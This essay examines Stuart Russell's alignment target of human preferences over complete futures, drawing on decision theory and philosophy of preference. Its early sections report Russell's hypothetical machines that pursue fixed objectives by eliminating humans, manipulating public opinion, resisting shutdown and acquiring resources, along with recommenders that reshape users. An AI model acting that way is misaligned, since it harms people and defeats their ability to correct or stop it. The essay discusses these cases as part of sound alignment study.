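# Human preferences as choices between complete futures: Stuart Russell's target for AI alignment and its problems

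## Russell's proposal and the ideas it rests on

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people want them to, or in ways that are good for people. Every approach to it needs an alignment target, which is what a system ought to satisfy or conform to. The target could be a user's instructions or a written code of conduct. In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell (2019) proposed that it be human preferences only. Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote the classic AI textbook with Peter Norvig. A preference here is a person's ranking of one option above another. Russell explains these rankings with a thought experiment in which someone watches two films, each showing a whole future life, and says which one she prefers.

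Others share Russell's idea. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists four theses about preferences and holds that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them. One is that an AI system serving a single person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences. Another is that maximising expected utility (explained below) is the standard of rational action. The definition of a preference therefore matters well beyond Russell's book. A preference might be a disposition to choose, meaning that a person would pick one option over another in stated conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. Or it might be the evaluation that usually lies behind such a choice. A machine built to serve the disposition could behave differently from one built to serve the evaluation, and Russell's writings give some support to both readings.

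### The trouble with fixed objectives

Russell starts from what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine an objective and the machine looks for the best way to achieve it. A route finder gets a quantity to minimise, such as travel time. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, gets a reward function, a rule that scores each situation, and learns to collect as much reward as it can. This approach worked well while machines were weak and had little scope to act, because anyone who put in the wrong objective could switch the machine off and try again.

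In Mindscape's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, a podcast interview from the COVID-19 lockdown, Russell gave an example of an objective that sounds admirable. Someone asks a machine to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level. A human assistant would interpret the request in light of everything else people care about. The machine has only the objective, and the simplest way to achieve it is to get rid of the humans whose economic activity produces the gas. If the user adds a rule against killing anyone, the machine could satisfy both the objective and the rule with a decades-long social media campaign persuading everybody that having children is immoral. More rules would block more of these plans, but the person writing them has to anticipate every plan that could be found by a machine that plans better than they do.

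A mistake in a machine's objective is harder to undo when the machine is more capable. A machine that has been switched off achieves nothing, so a sufficiently capable machine has reason to prevent interference whatever its fixed objective, with few exceptions. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, an essay that followed the book, Russell expects such a machine to acquire resources and defend itself against attempts to stop it. His main present-day example is the software that selects content on social media. He argues that it pursues clicks and gets more of them by changing users until their clicking is easier to predict. In the book he counted the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, but in the later essay he says only that the effect may be contributing to polarisation and extremism. The weaker claim is safer and is enough for his general argument.

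### The three principles

Russell traces the fault to a definition. We call people intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives, which is reasonable, since people are entitled to pursue their own objectives. AI researchers then applied the same definition to machines, and machines have no such entitlement. He would have researchers aim for machines whose actions achieve *our* objectives, and he offers three principles for building them:

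1. The machine has one objective, which is to realise human preferences as far as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

He addresses these to researchers and developers, as a guide to design. They are not laws for a machine to look up and obey.

A machine with this single objective would not value its own existence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Russell compared this with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which include a separate law of self-preservation. He thinks that law is unnecessary because a machine that serves people will keep itself in working order, since a broken machine is no use to them. He also prefers the word "preferences" to "values" because he does not want anyone to think he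 is installing a moral code.

Russell's proposal differs from the standard model in that the machine is uncertain of its objective. A machine that is certain of its objective has nothing to learn from a person shouting at it to stop. But if the machine is uncertain, a person reaching for the off switch is evidence that it is about to act against that person's preferences, which it aims to avoid. Russell and his colleagues formalized this as the assistance game, a model in which a machine must maximize a person's reward function without knowing what it is.

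On Russell's account, the principle about behaviour serves two purposes. It gives the term "human preferences" a definite connection to something a machine can observe, since the machine can't observe the preferences themselves, and it lets the machine become more useful as it learns. These purposes suggest different views of what preferences are. If choices give the term its meaning, preferences may seem to be simply facts about choice, whereas treating choices as evidence to learn from suggests that preferences are something else.

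Choosing the right target would not by itself make a machine safe, because a machine that learns may end up pursuing something other than what its designers trained it to pursue. Rohin Shah, who summarised Russell's book for his Alignment Newsletter, agreed with the move away from fixed objectives but thought Russell gave the impression that safety required only optimising the right objective, at least with one person and one machine.

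### The two films

Defining preferences by what people ordinarily do would be hopeless, because ordinary choices are full of mistakes. Russell points out that our preferences extend over our whole future lives and the lives of others, yet we cannot find the right moves even on a chessboard, which is tiny and has clear rules. He attributes these mistakes to the difficulty of the problem, not to the preferences. He thinks it reasonable to suppose that an adult has roughly consistent preferences over future lives, and he explains this with a test. If you watched two films, each describing a life you might lead in enough detail and breadth to amount to a virtual experience, Russell holds that "you could say which you prefer, or express indifference". He gives the test in his second chapter and repeats it in chapter 7, directly after the three principles, to define the word "preferences" in them.

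A film of the complete future describes how things go from now on, including everything the person might care about. The films are meant to remove two sources of doubt about what a person prefers. The first is ignorance of facts about oneself. Russell had deliberately never tasted durian, a fruit that some people adore and others compare to sewage, so he did not know whether he would like it. The second is the limit on how far anyone can think ahead. Shown two positions in the board game Go, Russell cannot tell which he prefers because he cannot work out all the consequences. A film lets the viewer taste the fruit and see the consequences.

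Russell writes that these preferences are "all-encompassing" and reach arbitrarily far into the future. They can concern other people as much as oneself, so the scheme covers a person who wants only to reduce the suffering of others. If the aim is only to prevent catastrophe, Russell can fall back on a weaker claim, that adults can recognise a catastrophic future when someone describes it in great detail. This is much easier to believe, but a machine could not use it to choose between two tolerable futures, which is most of what a useful machine has to do.

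Russell says that nobody can run the test. A school-leaver choosing between "librarian" and "coal miner" has only those two words to go on, not films of the futures. In an endnote, he explains that each word stands for a range of possible futures, some more likely than others, and that the chooser has to compare the two ranges while assuming that she acts as well as possible in every future. Economists call a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability, a lottery. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) built this into the definition and described our objectives as "our preferences among lotteries over complete futures".

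The change of wording adds information about how much a person prefers one future to another. Comparing films in pairs gives only a ranking from best to worst, which is too little for a machine that is never sure what its actions will lead to. Suppose an action will probably bring about the best of three futures but might bring about the worst. Whether to take it depends on how much better the best future is than the middle one. Choices among lotteries contain that information, which a ranking leaves out.

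### From choices to numbers

The formula draws on two ideas from twentieth-century economics. One comes from Paul Samuelson's 1938 article on consumer behaviour. Samuelson wanted a theory of demand that did not use utility, which earlier economists had often thought of as a quantity of satisfaction inside the consumer, so he based his theory only on purchases. If a shopper buys basket X when she could also have afforded basket Y, she has selected X over Y. To be consistent, she must then never buy Y when she can afford X. An observer with a list of prices and purchases can check this without assuming anything about her mind.

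Economists came to use the phrase "revealed preference" both for a preference that an observer infers from a person's choices and for a preference that consists of nothing more than those choices. Russell's test resembles Samuelson's method because both depend on what a person would pick, but Samuelson's shopper actually buys the basket, while no one will ever watch the films in Russell's test.

Russell's proposal also rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Its usual modern form starts from four axioms about a person's preferences among lotteries.

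Completeness is the axiom that, given any two lotteries, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Russell's test assumes this, since the viewer is allowed to pick a film or express indifference, but not to answer that the two lives can't be compared.

Transitivity means that a person who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Russell illustrates a violation with a diner who prefers sausage pizza to plain, plain to pineapple, and pineapple to sausage. The diner would pay for each swap and, after three payments, have the pizza he started with. A machine could not satisfy this cycle of preferences, but it could still satisfy the consistent ones, for instance by serving any of the three pizzas if he likes them all better than no pizza.

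Continuity means that if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as getting B for certain. This rules out an outcome so terrible that she would not accept even the smallest chance of it in return for a gain.

Independence means that if she prefers one lottery to another, mixing both in the same proportion with the same third lottery does not change her preference. The part the two options share should make no difference.

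Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four conditions has a utility function, which assigns a number to each future so that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. A lottery's expected utility is the sum, over its possible futures, of each future's number times its probability.

An example shows where the numbers come from. In future A, Alice writes novels and finds readers. In B she is a librarian. In C she writes novels that nobody reads. She prefers A to B and B to C. Offer her B for certain, or else a gamble between A and C, and vary the odds. At a 0.9 chance of A she gambles, at 0.5 she takes the library, and at 0.7 she is indifferent. Now set the utility of A at 1 and that of C at 0. Since B is exactly as good as the gamble, its utility must be

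0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

This one number also determines what Alice should prefer in choices she has never considered. Take a plan with a 0.6 chance of A, a 0.2 chance of B and a 0.2 chance of C. Its expected utility is 0.6 + 0.14 + 0 = 0.74, so she should prefer it to the library. By the independence axiom, she can replace the B in the plan with the gamble she finds equally good, a 0.7 chance of A and a 0.3 chance of C. The plan then amounts to a 0.74 chance of A and a 0.26 chance of C, which is better than that gamble and therefore better than B. This makes the theory attractive for a machine, which can measure a few preferences and work out many others from them.

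The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. If A is 100 and C is 20, B becomes 76 and the plan 79.2, and every preference stays the same. Alice's preferences determine only that B lies seven tenths of the way from C to A. So it makes no sense to say that one future is twice as good as another, or that Alice and someone else would be equally well off because each has a value of 0.7.

Russell tried a version of this on his graduate students. He asked how likely a prize of a billion dollars would have to be before they gave up a guaranteed ten million, and they answered around 50 per cent. On a utility scale where no money is 0 and a billion dollars is 1, ten million dollars is therefore about 0.5, although it is only a hundredth of the money.

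People break the axioms, and Russell grants that they do so systematically. The French economist Maurice Allais described a standard case in 1953. Russell needs only the weaker claim that people's preferences over complete futures are roughly consistent, and he does not defend the theory as a description of how they behave. He supports the weaker claim with the two films and an appeal to what is reasonable, but offers no experimental evidence.

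Much of the technical work adds one more assumption, stationarity. If two futures begin with the same event and you prefer the first, you still prefer it once the event has happened. The utility of a whole future then breaks up into a sum of rewards for its successive states:

U = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and γ is a discount factor that usually makes later rewards count for less. Samuelson proposed this form in 1937 as a mathematical convenience. Inverse reinforcement learning, the method of inferring from someone's behaviour which rewards they are pursuing, usually searches for a function of this kind. Russell says that rational agents need not satisfy stationarity and that it rules out changes in a person's preferences over time, which do happen.

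### Two readings of Russell

The theorem starts from preferences and ends with numbers. It leaves open what the preferences are, and this is where Russell's text divides.

On the constitutive reading, a preference is a disposition to choose. "Alice prefers A to B" means that she would pick A over B in the right conditions, and a machine that could predict her choices perfectly would have nothing more to learn about her preferences. On the evidential reading, choices are only evidence of a preference. The preference itself might be an evaluative representation, a state of mind that represents one thing as better than another and is distinct from the tendency to choose it.

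The passage that most favours the constitutive reading, which identifies preferences with choices, comes in Russell's discussion of the third principle. He imagines a preference that has no effect on any choice a person might make, actual or hypothetical, and comments that "it would probably be meaningless to say that the preference exists". This claim, which he hedges with "probably", gives only a necessary condition, that every real preference shows up in some possible choice. Someone could likewise hold that a magnetic field must be able to move something without thinking that the field is the same thing as the movements. Saying that a preference has an effect on choices even suggests that it is a cause distinct from them.

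Russell's remarks about utility also seem to point this way, though they offer less support than they appear to. He writes that maximising expected utility is "a purely external description" of a rational entity. On Mindscape he explained that a rational person need not have a number in her head for each future and only acts as if she did. For example, your eyelid closes when a finger approaches your eye, which is rational but involves no calculation. But someone can regard utility numbers as a bookkeeping device and still hold that the preferences they summarise are real states of mind.

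A good deal of Russell's text supports the evidential reading. He writes that "imperfection comes between human preferences and human choices", and that a machine must allow for this imperfection to treat choices as evidence. His example is Lee Sedol, the former world Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016. Lee wanted to win, but he could not see far enough ahead and played at least one move that guaranteed his defeat. It would be absurd to infer from such a move that he wanted to lose.

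Russell also admits a much wider range of evidence than choices in the ordinary sense. *If We Succeed* lists commands, requests, permissions, inaction, artefacts and social structures. In the book, he imagines an alien who visits the Earth while all the humans are away on holiday. The alien finds vases in the middle of tables and could infer that the owners do not want them to fall and break. Russell describes love and gratitude as "partially constitutive of our preferences". If an emotion can be part of a preference, the preference is more than a disposition to choose.

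A defender of the constitutive reading can answer most of this. Lee Sedol chose between moves, but had he watched one film in which he won and another in which he lost, he would have picked the one in which he won. His mistake was making a move that did not match his disposition to choose among complete futures. Commands and vases can be evidence of that disposition as easily as of anything deeper. Russell comes close to saying this. He writes that simple choices between badly described options provide indirect evidence of underlying preferences but "are not constitutive of those preferences", and adds that this is why he put the notion in terms of future lives. That could mean that choices between complete lives *are* constitutive, or equally that they are just much better evidence. Both sides can accept his claim that there is an answer to which film you would prefer, based on who you are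 now, just as there is an answer to whether you will like durian.

The readings differ only where someone would watch both films to the end and still pick the life he thinks worse. Imagine a man who would choose the film in which he never leaves his home town, because leaving frightens him, although he judges the other life better. On the constitutive reading, he prefers to stay, and a machine should help him stay. On the evidential reading, his choice needs explaining, much as Lee Sedol's move did, and the explanation may count against taking it at face value. The films make up for short foresight, but he could watch both and still be frightened. Russell does allow that some emotional reactions lead people to act against their preferences, and his example is a mother who slaps her child in anger and may regret it at once. He comes closest to a rule for identifying such cases when he says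 that people recognise them afterwards as less than rational. He may be appealing to the person's evaluation of what she did, or to a further disposition, namely what she would choose if she had the moment again.

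## Describing the futures to be compared

Somebody has to decide what goes into Russell's two films before anyone can watch them. Russell asks for complete futures, but people almost never compare options that way. They say they prefer lemonade to cocoa, or Rome to the mountains, and other people usually understand them well enough. A machine that acts on such short descriptions can make mistakes that a friend would not.

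### What a short description leaves out

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), Alice is deciding whether to buy lemonade or cocoa for the weekend. She prefers lemonade in hot weather and cocoa in cold, so "Alice drinks lemonade" has no fixed value for her. Adding the weather to the description helps, but if a friend who loves cocoa is visiting, the description must include the friend too.

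The purchase also has effects unrelated to the drink. Suppose only a shop across town sells lemonade, and driving there would make Alice late to collect her daughter. An assistant that knew only that she prefers lemonade to cocoa would send her across town anyway.

The philosopher Pollock, in *Evaluative Cognition*, explains why people get into this position. They use values to pick goals, which are only partial descriptions of how they want the world to be. This keeps planning manageable. But they also need values to judge the plans for reaching those goals, because a plan has side effects and can even change what the goal is worth. In Pollock's example, someone wants vanilla ice cream, and a friend will give him some if he eats a dill pickle first. Eating the pickle gets him the ice cream but makes it much less attractive.

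A complete future includes both the side effects and the pickle. Its description needs to include only what matters to the person, not every atom, and people may value things as they picture them rather than as physics describes them. But nobody has a list of what matters to Alice, so anyone who uses a shorter description assumes that whatever it leaves out makes no difference to her.

### Small worlds and the grand world

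In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage named the two ways of describing a choice, the grand world and the small world, in a theory that extended expected utility to cases where the probabilities aren't given. In the grand world, a person makes a single decision about how to live her whole life, taking every contingency into account. Savage thought this was far beyond human powers, and said the same of planning a picnic on those principles. People instead carve out a small world and decide within it. Each state of a small world combines many states of the grand world, and each consequence is itself uncertain. For example, "a hot Saturday" covers many different Saturdays, and "lemonade" covers all the ways the weekend might go with lemonade in the fridge.

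Savage showed that someone who models a choice in a small world can get a person's beliefs wrong even when all her choices are consistent. Suppose Alice thinks a hot Saturday and a cold one equally likely. Lemonade is worth 3 to her if it is hot and 1 if it is cold, and having no drink is worth 0. A ticket that pays out lemonade only on a hot Saturday is therefore worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Compare it with a raffle ticket that has a chance p of winning lemonade whatever the weather, which is worth

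p × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 2p.

Alice is indifferent between the tickets when p is 0.75. An observer who assumes lemonade is worth the same to her in any weather will conclude that she puts the chance of a hot Saturday at 75 per cent, when she actually puts it at 50. A machine that made this inference might act on the wrong probability. Checking her choices against the axioms would not expose the mistake, because they satisfy the axioms.

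Savage thought being fooled like this was unlikely, but he admitted that he could not give a usable test for when a small world is safe. He found the case of a raffle reassuring, since the winning number doesn't affect what the prize is worth, but few household decisions are so separate from everything else.

The obvious repair is to put the weather into the outcome, so that the prize becomes "lemonade in hot weather", but then Alice must have preferences about nonsensical options. Savage's theorem assumes that she has preferences among all possible ways of assigning outcomes to states, including a ticket that delivers lemonade in hot weather if Saturday is cold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the theory needs more of these options as the outcomes become more detailed.

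### More futures than anyone could rank

Describing futures in more detail also greatly increases their number. Suppose someone has 80 years to live, and her possible futures differ in just one yes-or-no respect each day, such as whether she goes out in the evening. That gives 29,200 differences and 2²⁹²⁰⁰ futures, or about 10⁸⁷⁹⁰. Finding the best of N futures by comparing two at a time takes N − 1 choices. Her 80 years contain about 2.5 billion seconds, so if she made one choice every second until she died, she could work out which evenings to go out for only one 31-day month, provided the other 29,169 days stayed the same.

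So almost none of the choices that Russell's test refers to will ever take place. This does not refute the constitutive reading, since a disposition can exist without ever being exercised. A glass is fragile even if it never breaks. But a glass has a structure that makes it fragile, and something about this woman must likewise determine how she would choose between futures she has never thought of.

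Pollock argues that people cannot store their preferences as a ranking. Suppose that 150 features of the world matter to someone, which he considers a low estimate, and that each is either present or absent. A ranking would have to include all 2¹⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁵. Pollock counts more generously and arrives at 2³⁰⁰. He cites an estimate that human memory holds about a billion bits. He concludes that people do have these preferences but compute them from something more compact.

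His candidate is a set of numbers that gives each feature one value if it is present and another if it is absent, for 300 entries in all. The value of a combination is the sum of the entries that apply to it. Rankings don't allow this, because positions in a ranking can't be added. If Alice ranks a garden above a short commute, and a short commute above a spare room, we can't tell from this whether she would give up the garden to get both of the others.

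By default, the person adds the values of separate features, but where two features interact, as pickle and ice cream do, the person stores a separate value for the combination. The storage needed depends on how common interactions are. An entry for every pair of the 150 features would add 11,175 numbers, and an entry for every group of three another 551,300, which still fits in a billion bits. But if everything in a life affected the value of everything else, the list would again need 10⁴⁵ values. Pollock assumes that most features are independent, which is less obvious for whole lives than for desserts, since people care about how one part of a life leads to another.

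The argument is strong against stored rankings but weaker in favour of numbers for features, because a brain might work out its choices by some other compact method. In both cases, a person's countless dispositions to choose come from something much smaller in her brain. Defenders of the constitutive reading can say that this only underlies the preference, as chemical bonds underlie the fragility of glass. It would still be the most useful thing for a machine to learn about, because the machine could use it to predict choices that it will never observe.

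### Maurice's holiday

In 1991 the philosopher John Broome described a case that is more of a problem for the constitutive reading, because it involves a preference that no choice could express. Someone offers Maurice holidays two at a time. He would rather stay at home than go to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering, which frightens him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would be cowardly when he could have been in the mountains.

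This looks like the cycle of the diner with his three pizzas. Maurice can reply that it only looks that way because "staying at home" runs together two different things. If he stays at home after turning down Rome, he has a quiet week. If he stays at home after turning down the mountains, he has a quiet week and feels like a coward. With the two separated, his order from best to worst is:

1. home, having turned down Rome
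2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. home, having turned down the mountains

The cycle is gone, but transitivity now requires Maurice to prefer staying at home, having turned down only Rome, to mountaineering. Nobody can offer him that choice, because once the mountains are on offer, staying at home means turning them down. He would then get the bottom item on the list, not the top one. *Rational choice*, a paper about consistency across sequences of decisions, opens with a dispositional definition, on which a person prefers A to B if she is disposed to take A when B is the only alternative. That situation cannot arise for this pair, so Maurice's preference, if he has one, must be something other than a plain disposition to choose.

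Broome also worried that the repair was too easy. If Maurice may split an option whenever his choices form a cycle, so may everyone else, and no pattern of choice will violate transitivity. A machine that could redescribe options without limit would never find a mistake in anyone's behaviour. It could infer that Lee Sedol wanted to make his losing move because he valued putting a stone on that particular point.

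### Ways of keeping the comparison

Broome's own solution is to count two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. If cowardice is a good reason for Maurice to care which trip he turned down, staying at home counts as two different outcomes. Otherwise it counts as one, and his preferences are inconsistent. Transitivity can then rule out some preferences again, but somebody has to judge which of Maurice's concerns are reasonable. That is awkward for Russell, who does not want to build a moral code into the machine.

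Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, published in 1965, allows descriptions of any coarseness. The desirability of a coarse description p is an average over the more specific ways in which it could come true, each weighted by its probability given p:

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) · P(pᵢ | p)

With Alice's numbers, lemonade is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. If the forecast gives a 90 per cent chance of heat, it is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. She never has to describe a complete future, and she can add detail wherever it makes a difference. Jeffrey's theory also avoids Savage's nonsensical tickets, because its ranking includes only what the person considers possible. One drawback is that the same preferences can fit two sets of beliefs that disagree even about which of two events is more likely. The theory also weakens the connection between preference and choice, since Alice can prefer a dry weekend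 to a wet one although nobody can choose the weather.

Someone who wants to keep that connection can turn to hypothetical choice, as in Russell's test. If Maurice watches one film in which he turns down Rome and stays at home, and another in which he goes climbing, he can surely say which he prefers. James Dreier argued in 1996 that preferences of this impossible kind do no harm, and was content to treat the choice as a thought experiment. But picking a film is also something Maurice does. If he passes over the climbing film, he may feel that he has just turned down the mountains, and be ashamed. The test works only if the act of picking is part of neither future and he doesn't mind what it shows about him. He is then reporting which of two lives he thinks better rather than choosing a holiday. This is still a disposition to pick something, but it is hard to see what guides the pick except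 his evaluation.

A utility function built from features handles the case more directly. Franz Dietrich and Christian List proposed a framework in which preferences depend on the properties that a person sees in each option, including how it relates to the other options on offer. For Maurice, we can set home at 0 and subtract 1 for boredom in Rome, 2 for fear in the mountains, and 3 for the cowardice of staying at home when he could have gone climbing. These numbers yield all three of his choices. They also rank staying at home after turning down only Rome (0) above mountaineering (−2), a comparison that nobody could offer him as a choice.

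Another hypothetical traveller, Maria, makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. Home is worth 0 to her, the mountains 1 and Rome 2, except that Rome is worth −1 when she could have stayed at home, because she then gets homesick there. Like Maurice, she picks home over Rome, Rome over the mountains, and the mountains over home. Yet she prefers mountaineering, at 1, to staying at home having turned down only Rome, at 0. Maurice disagrees with her about this comparison, which neither of them could ever face as a choice, even though they make the same choice between any two holidays.

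A machine could face this choice, though. A travel assistant can book the climbing trip, or it can mention only Rome and let its user stay at home. Nobody could offer Maurice those two outcomes as alternatives, and the right one for him differs from the right one for Maria. The assistant could tell which kind of person its user was by offering all three holidays at once, since Maurice would then go to Rome and Maria to the mountains, so choices remain good evidence of preferences. A defender of the constitutive reading could say that the preference consists in the whole pattern of such choices, with the numbers as a convenient summary. This is defensible, but it gives up the simple idea that preferring A to B is being disposed to take A over B.

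### How a bad description shows in behaviour

If a machine's description of the future omits a feature, the machine treats futures that differ only in that feature as equally good, so it will give up any amount of that feature for the smallest gain in one it does represent. Alice's shopping assistant would send her across town to save a few pence on lemonade, and this would count as a success under its objective. Russell expects machines with fixed objectives to behave this way outside the laboratory, because people have very little chance of specifying objectives completely.

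The uncertain machine Russell proposes instead should generally avoid changing attributes of the world whose value to people it does not know. This is an improvement, but it protects only the attributes that the machine represents. The proof that such a machine will not leave people worse off depends on assumptions about which reward functions it considers possible at the start. If none of those functions takes account of a child waiting at the school gate, the machine will not learn that it matters whether Alice is late to pick the child up, even after observing her for years.

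Missing context, by contrast, makes the person seem fickle. Alice buys lemonade in July and cocoa in December, and a machine with no variable for the weather may treat half of her purchases as mistakes, or keep equal stocks of both all year. A machine with only one entry for "home" would treat Maurice as irrational and might overrule one of his choices. Inconsistent choices alone do not show whether the person or the description is at fault, so a designer has reason to look for a missing feature before blaming the user.

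Adding every available detail would not solve the problem. No two Saturdays are alike in all respects, so a machine that treated every difference as potentially important could not apply what it learned on one Saturday to the next, and would have to ask Alice about the drinks again every week.

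## Setting the conditions under which a choice counts

Suppose Ruth is offered a job abroad. If she were asked tonight, at the end of a bad week, she would turn it down. If she first spent a month reading about the country and talking to people who had moved there, she would accept. If she first experienced both lives virtually, she would turn it down. She has all three dispositions now, but each has a different trigger, the condition under which it would show. If her preference is a disposition to choose, the builder of a machine has to specify which trigger counts.

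The choices that count could be the ones people actually make, the ones they would make with good information, or the ones they would make after full virtual experience of both futures. These are the main options. Russell's definition uses virtual experience, but a machine would mostly observe ordinary choices. A designer may select one of these options just by picking a learning method. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), inverse reinforcement learning corresponds to revealed preferences, while methods that try to remove cognitive biases might count as attempts to recover informed preferences.

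### Choices as people make them

Ordinary choices have the advantage that people actually make them, so a machine that follows them does not have to guess what Ruth would do in a state she will never be in. It also does not overrule her choices in favor of those a wiser version of her would make.

Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) describes the problems with relying on people's actual choices. People choose things that harm them because they don't know what will follow, are addicted, or care too little about the future. Some people want to hurt others. People also adapt their wants to what they can get, so a machine that served the wants of a badly treated group might help to keep it badly treated. Better information would correct choices made in ignorance, but a well-informed person can still want to hurt others. Gabriel adds that behaviour is a reliable guide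 to preferences only for choices that people face in real life, and nobody faces a choice between complete futures.

Ordinary choices also vary from one occasion to the next. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) reports an experiment in which about 300 people each made 75 choices among lotteries, going through the same 15 menus five times. About 26 per cent chose throughout as if they had one stable ranking. Even after the researchers merged each person's answers to the same menu, over 70 per cent chose one lottery over another from one menu and did the opposite from a different menu.

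A machine could average out random slips, but *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) points out that choices also change systematically with how the options are presented. In the classic demonstration, published in 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told students to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72 per cent took the certain option. Another group chose between the certain death of 400 people and a one-third chance that nobody would die. These are the same two options in different words, but only 22 per cent took the certain one. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently with the other wording.

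Many Labs, a replication project that published its findings in 2014, repeated the experiment in a series with more than 6,000 participants in 36 samples and found the effect again, at roughly half its original size. A machine that acts on people's ordinary choices must therefore favour one wording or weight the wordings by how often people hear them, and that frequency has nothing to do with how much anyone cares about the 600 people.

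### Dispositions that do not show

Perhaps wording, tiredness and fear only hide what a person is really disposed to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a fragile glass wrapped in packing material. The glass wouldn't break if struck, yet it seems as fragile as before. Philosophers say that the packing masks its disposition to break. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but if a man who hates styrofoam would hear any blow to the dish and come over to tear it apart, the dish would break if struck. It therefore mimics a fragile one. Likewise, Ruth's bad week might mask a disposition to go abroad, and if a persuasive recruiter got her to sign a contract for a job she doesn't want, she might mimic someone disposed to choose it.

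The philosophers Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen reject this account of the glass. They hold that the wrapped glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck *without the packing*. The disagreement matters much more for Ruth than for the glass, because she has one disposition when tired and another when rested, and the builder has to pick one. Calling her tiredness a mask assumes that her rested choice is the real one, but the fact that she has both dispositions doesn't show this.

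### Choices with good information

Of the things that can hide what a person really prefers, ignorance is the easiest to recognise. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Few people would think a machine helped her by arranging the wedding.

Philosophers have built theories of a person's good on this thought. A LessWrong essay co-written by the user crazy88 traces them to Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 considered the idea that a man's good is what he would desire if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of his options. John Rawls, John Harsanyi and Peter Railton later offered their own versions. These full-information theories define what is good for a person, whereas Russell defines what she prefers, but both rely on the choice of someone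 who knows far more than any real person does.

A modest version is practical. Ruth can spend a month finding out about the job, and a machine can help her or predict what she would conclude. But somebody has to decide which facts to give her and how to present them. The students in the disease experiment had all the relevant facts in both versions of the question, and the wording still affected their choices.

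Information can also remove the desire it was supposed to clarify. The LessWrong essay gives the example of someone who wants to see a film and has good reason to look up the times. A fully informed version of her already knows the times, so she doesn't want to look them up. A machine that acted on the informed version's desires would therefore not tell the real person when the film starts.

This is an example of the conditional fallacy, which Robert Shope named in 1978. The fallacy is to explain what a thing is like now by what would happen under some condition, while overlooking that the condition could itself change the thing. For example, a dead electrical wire might be connected to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. A test that counts a wire as live if it would conduct electricity when touched would misclassify this one.

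The same thing can happen to people. *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy* (Hyun, 2015) describes Ms. Introvert, who gets lonely without company but takes weeks to recover from any conversation. She has seen nobody for a long time, and an old friend is in town, so she has an excellent reason to call him. But if an ideally wise adviser first talked with her about whether to call, that conversation would give her all the company she could stand, and she would no longer want to call him.

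Railton's theory can handle some of these cases. As *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy* explains, the theory is based on what the informed person would want her actual, uninformed self to want. The informed filmgoer doesn't need the times but can see that her uninformed self does. Whether or not she is rested, Ms. Introvert might recommend the call for a version of herself who had not yet spoken to anyone.

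### A viewer changed by the films

Full virtual experience shows the viewer how each life would feel, which a month of reading cannot do, but it is also far more likely to change her. Russell compares the test to tasting durian, but tasting a fruit doesn't change your character. Suppose a shy man watches a film in which he spends twenty years in public life, in enough detail to amount to living it. By the end he may have lost his shyness, and he picks public life. The test then measures a preference that the film itself created, much as the device makes the wire live. A film of life as a soldier might frighten him so badly that he would choose anything quiet.

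Railton's device helps here too. The builder can ask the viewer which life he wants for the shy man who sat down to watch. The viewer remembers the shyness and can allow for how much the early years would hurt. But the machine would then be serving one person's wishes about another, and the two may not care about the same things. The philosopher Connie Rosati made this objection to full-information theories in 1995. Norlin (1995), in a review of *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, illustrates it with someone who lacks empathy. To understand her options fully, her informed self must be able to feel what her friends feel, but the actual woman may be no more moved by this self's advice than someone who hates chocolate is by the cravings of an imaginary chocolate addict. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends the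 theories against Rosati by counting a person's ideals about who to become as part of her existing motivation. This would help the shy man if he already wished to be bolder, but it gives less help to someone without that wish.

The act of choosing can distort the result even when watching the films doesn't change the viewer, as when Maurice felt cowardly for turning down the mountains. In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) find that the standard economic method has fundamental difficulties when choosing itself brings guilt, pride or anxiety. They redefine each option by the sensations it produces and combine evidence from choices with people's reports of their well-being, so their method no longer relies on choices alone.

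### Whether one person can appreciate both lives

David Sobel raised a more fundamental objection, which would apply even if we could undo any damage the films did. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argued that the full-information approach is unworkable because some lives can be judged only by someone who has experienced them, and experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. For example, someone who has just lived as a celebrated violinist would remember that life during the next film, in which she is a nun, but the nun whose life she is meant to sample has no such memories.

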